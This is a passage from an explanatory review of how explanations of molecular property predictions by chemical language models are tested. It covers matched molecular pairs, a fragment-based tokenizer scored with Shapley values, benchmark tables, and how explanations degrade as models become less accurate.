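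In the other dataset, every molecule has as many nitrogens as oxygens, and the property is the average of the two counts. This formula gives both elements equal credit, but a model can predict the property perfectly by counting only oxygens. One accurate model ranked the oxygens first every time and the nitrogens just below them. Its score is 1 if only the oxygens count as correct and 0 if only the nitrogens do.

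Sums are also ambiguous, because two atoms that contribute −2 in total could have scores of −1 and −1 or −3 and +1. *MolLedger* (2026), a graph network that predicts properties as sums of atom scores, reduces this ambiguity by training the scores to correlate with chemical values such as Crippen's. This should make the scores more sensible, but their agreement with Crippen's values is then no longer an independent test.

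### Pairs of measured molecules

A matched molecular pair is two molecules that differ only in one substituent, a group of atoms attached at a particular place. If a laboratory has measured the same property for both, the difference shows the effect of the swap. Suppose a compound has a log solubility of −2.0 with a methyl group and −0.8 with an OH group. The measured effect of replacing methyl with OH is +1.2. An explanation that assigns −0.3 to the methyl group and +0.7 to the OH group implies an effect of +1.0.

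One can then calculate how closely the ranking of implied effects matches the ranking of measured effects over many pairs. This test needs no list of good and bad atoms, and it allows for an OH group mattering more in one molecule than in another. But it requires signed scores, and the SMILES2vec mask weights are never negative. They can rate the OH group as important without indicating whether it raises or lowers solubility.

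Kang and colleagues used such pairs in November 2026 to test Structure-Aligned Tokenization (SAT), their way of feeding molecules to a language model. SAT first converts the SMILES string into a molecular graph. Each atom becomes one token with ten fields, including its element, charge, number of hydrogens and whether it belongs to a ring. The token's embedding is the sum of its fields' embeddings. A charged nitrogen, `[N+]`, is therefore one token instead of four characters, and nitrobenzene takes 14 tokens instead of 20. Ring digits, parentheses and bond signs remain separate tokens, in a standard order.

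SAT finds fragments by cutting bonds outside rings according to rules based on chemical synthesis, then merging small pieces until at most ten remain. Ten fields describe each atom, and one of them records whether the atom is present. SAT removes a fragment by setting this field to 0 for its atoms. The other fields, including element and charge, stay in the input unchanged, so the network has to learn to ignore them for removed atoms.

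A special form of pretraining teaches the network to do so. In half of the examples, the network receives only some of a molecule's fragments as present and predicts 187 calculated properties, or descriptors, of the part that remains. Kang and colleagues calculate the correct values after capping the cut bonds with hydrogen. The network also learns to predict how much each fragment contributes to these descriptors. Because the researchers later test explanations against Crippen's logP, they leave out that descriptor and related ones.

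A fragment's score is its Shapley value, the average that SHAP estimates. Suppose a molecule has an OH group and a carbon chain, and the predictions relative to an empty molecule are:

| Fragments present | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| OH group | 1 |
| Chain | −2 |
| Both | −1.5 |

Adding the OH group raises the prediction by 1 when it comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.75. Adding the chain lowers the prediction by 2 when it comes first and by 2.5 when it comes second, so its score is −2.25. The two scores add up to −1.5, the full prediction. With ten fragments there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to run them all.

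### What SAT achieved

Kang and colleagues wrote each of 2,000 molecules in 20 notations: 18 with the atoms in random order, one in Kekulé form and one with the hydrogens written out. SAT produced the same input from all 20 notations of a molecule. Predictions and explanations also stayed the same on all 13 tasks where the researchers checked them. SMILES tokenizers can also produce identical inputs if each string is first converted to a standard form, but their vocabulary is fixed. One of them, Atom-in-SMILES, produced unknown tokens for 9.5% of molecules with metals, while SAT produced none.

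The table shows how well the explanations ranked the measured effects of swapping substituents. Most baselines are language models with the same architecture but different tokenizers, pretrained to fill in hidden tokens. The last two columns show models that use Atom-in-SMILES, which adds information about an atom's surroundings to its token. One was pretrained to fill in hidden tokens and the other was pretrained on descriptors.

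| Property | SAT | Best hidden-token baseline | Atom-in-SMILES, hidden tokens | Atom-in-SMILES, descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | 0.864 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.878 |
| Solubility (ESOL) | 0.830 | 0.729 | 0.520 | 0.846 |
| Hydration energy | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.819 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE | 0.575 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.650 |
| Clearance | 0.172 | 0.450 | 0.389 | 0.489 |
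| Activity, target 214 | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.669 |
| Activity, target 233 | 0.484 | 0.453 | 0.431 | 0.559 |
| Activity, target 234 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.579 | 0.677 |

Compared with the hidden-token baselines, SAT has the highest correlation on six of the eight tasks, though its lead on target 234 is within the margin of error. Atom-in-SMILES with descriptors does significantly better than SAT on four tasks and significantly worse on none. On solubility, learning descriptors raised the correlation for Atom-in-SMILES from 0.520 to 0.846. SAT's correlation was 0.608 with hidden-token pretraining and 0.830 with the special pretraining. Much of SAT's advantage therefore seems to come from learning descriptors, which give the model a good deal of chemical information, and less from its tokens or removal method.

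This is surprising, because the rival had learned descriptors only for whole molecules and never trained on partial ones. For this test, familiarity with removed fragments may matter less than knowledge of chemistry. The method of removal still matters. On an artificial property that sums a random weight for each type of fragment, one trained SAT model's explanations had a correlation of 0.585 with the true weights when a mask token replaced the elements, and 0.735 when the presence field was used instead.

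The pairs provide limited evidence. Kang and colleagues used only pairs whose substituents match SAT's fragments, which was true of 21% of the possible cuts for solubility. Of the 210 solubility pairs, only 13 consist of two test molecules. If a model has memorised the measurements for both molecules in a pair, it can reproduce the total difference, and the explanation only has to assign that difference to the right fragment, which is easier than predicting the effect of a new swap.

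The gain in consistency did not always reduce accuracy. SAT's predictions matched or beat those of the strongest competing tokenizer on 11 of 18 tasks. On six of the other seven, the estimated loss was at most 5%. On the seventh, hydration energy, the error was 15.1% higher.

### Clearance and the two sources of error

Clearance is how quickly the body removes a drug. SAT's explanations have a correlation of only 0.172 with the measured effects, which might suggest that the explanations are poor. Kang and colleagues therefore split the comparison in two.

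| Comparison for clearance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Implied effect and predicted difference | 0.906 |
| Predicted difference and measured difference | 0.197 |
| Implied effect and measured difference | 0.172 |

The explanations follow the model closely, but the model predicts the differences badly. Even if the explanations had followed it perfectly, the last correlation would have been 0.197. Comparing with measurements tests the model and the explanation together, so only the first row tests the explanation alone. Even there, agreement with the model's predicted difference does not prove that each fragment's score is faithful.

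The model's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Its average error on clearance was 47.0, nearly the same as the 47.1 of a baseline using standard SMILES strings, yet the baseline's explanations reached a correlation of 0.450. Two models can be equally accurate across a varied set of molecules but differ in how well they handle small changes to one molecule. Part of SAT's problem came from an extra training term that makes the fragments' contributions add up to the prediction. Removing that term raised the correlation on clearance to 0.353 but lowered it on solubility and two other tasks.

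### Explanations of less accurate models

Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, studied how explanations change as a model gets worse. They applied five explanation methods to a SMILES model that combines a transformer with convolutions. The model recognised functional groups perfectly on the test set, and the methods highlighted the right atoms, though Grad-CAM also marked their neighbours. When the model predicted the results of a bacterial test for mutations, its AUC was 0.85. In the examples they show, all five methods found groups known to cause mutations, such as a ring of one oxygen and two carbons.

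They then flipped between 5% and 50% of the training labels at random and trained the model again. As the model's AUC fell, the methods agreed less with one another, with a sharp drop in agreement at an AUC of about 0.65. Khasanova and Tetko call this an "explainability cliff". For a model that predicts which compounds enter the brain, agreement declined more gradually, so 0.65 is not a general threshold.

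They attribute the disagreement mainly to unreliable models rather than the explanation methods. That is plausible, but agreement between methods is an imperfect measure of quality. Integrated gradients and two closely related methods gave nearly identical results at every noise level, even when the model had learned little, probably because their calculations are similar. A model trained on wrong labels may also actually rely on scattered, meaningless atoms.

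One of their experiments supports this second reading. When they changed the labels only for molecules with a particular harmful group, the explanations became unstable mainly for that group, so the instability seems to reflect what the model had failed to learn.

A highly accurate model can still give chemically incorrect explanations, as the perfect ADRB2 network shows. In Matveieva and Polishchuk's hardest dataset, a molecule is active if two particular atoms lie a certain distance apart. Some models classified more than 70% of molecules correctly, averaged over the two classes, but their explanations ranked the two atoms no better than chance. SMILES2vec makes large errors, so a mask that contradicts chemistry could well accurately show the model's mistake. Checking each molecule's prediction error alongside its mask would be a simple way to look for such cases.
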